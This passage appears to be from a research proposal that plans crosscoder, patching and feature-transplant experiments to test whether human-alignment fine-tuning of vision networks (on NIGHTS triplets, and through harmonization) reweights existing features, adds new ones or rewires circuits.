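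The next step is to train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the original and all ten copies, at two or more layers so that there are connections to compare. A feature that appears in all five aligned copies would reduce the error in five networks at once, so the crosscoder would favour consistent effects of alignment over accidents of one run. Latent Scaling should confirm every apparently exclusive feature, and a second crosscoder with different starting weights should find it again. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, offers an additional check, which is to train an SAE on the original network and then fine-tune it along with the network to follow how each feature changes. Untrained dictionaries are also worth including as a baseline, as Longon and colleagues did in their toy experiments, because long lists of sparse activations can raise similarity scores on their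 own.

Researchers would use attribution to find the strongest candidate connections and then patch them one at a time. Each photograph needs at least two corrupted versions, one without the object and one with a different background. The researchers would test whether aligned copies of the network differ from placebo copies by more than copies of the same kind differ from each other.

Finally, the researchers would transplant features from the aligned copies into the original and remove them from the aligned copies. They should measure the effects with tests that the tuning did not target, such as the fine-grained triplets from Levels, the recognition of partly visible objects, and recordings from object-selective IT neurons. Agreement on THINGS would be a poor choice, since tuning on NIGHTS tends to lower it. If a change to the original improves only its NIGHTS score, it has reproduced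 the effect of the training without making the model see in a more human-like way.

Different explanations of what alignment does predict different results:

| Explanation | Features | Connections | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted old features | The same features in both networks, at different strengths | All effects of a feature change by about the same factor | Rescaling features in the original reproduces the gains |
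| New features | Features that all aligned copies have and that the original and placebo copies lack, even by Latent Scaling | New connections to and from these features | Removing them undoes the gains, and a simple classifier cannot find the property in the original's activations |
| Rewired circuits | The same features at similar strengths | Some effects of a feature change and others do not | Rescaling fails, but changing individual connections reproduces the gains |
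| Effect of training on triplets in general | The same changes in aligned and placebo copies | The same changes in aligned and placebo copies | Changes transplanted from placebo copies work equally well |

Reweighting seems the most likely result for this pair. A single matrix was enough to bring several networks' representations much closer to human similarity judgments, and Minder and colleagues cite many studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted abilities a language model already had. But most of this evidence concerns coarse-grained judgments or language, and the tuning for NIGHTS was fine-grained.

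For harmonization, researchers would first have to make closely matched models. They could continue ImageNet training on three copies of one trained transformer, one with the correct human maps, one with mismatched maps, and one without any maps. Patching the watermark feature in all three would show whether the human maps changed the feature itself or only its connections.
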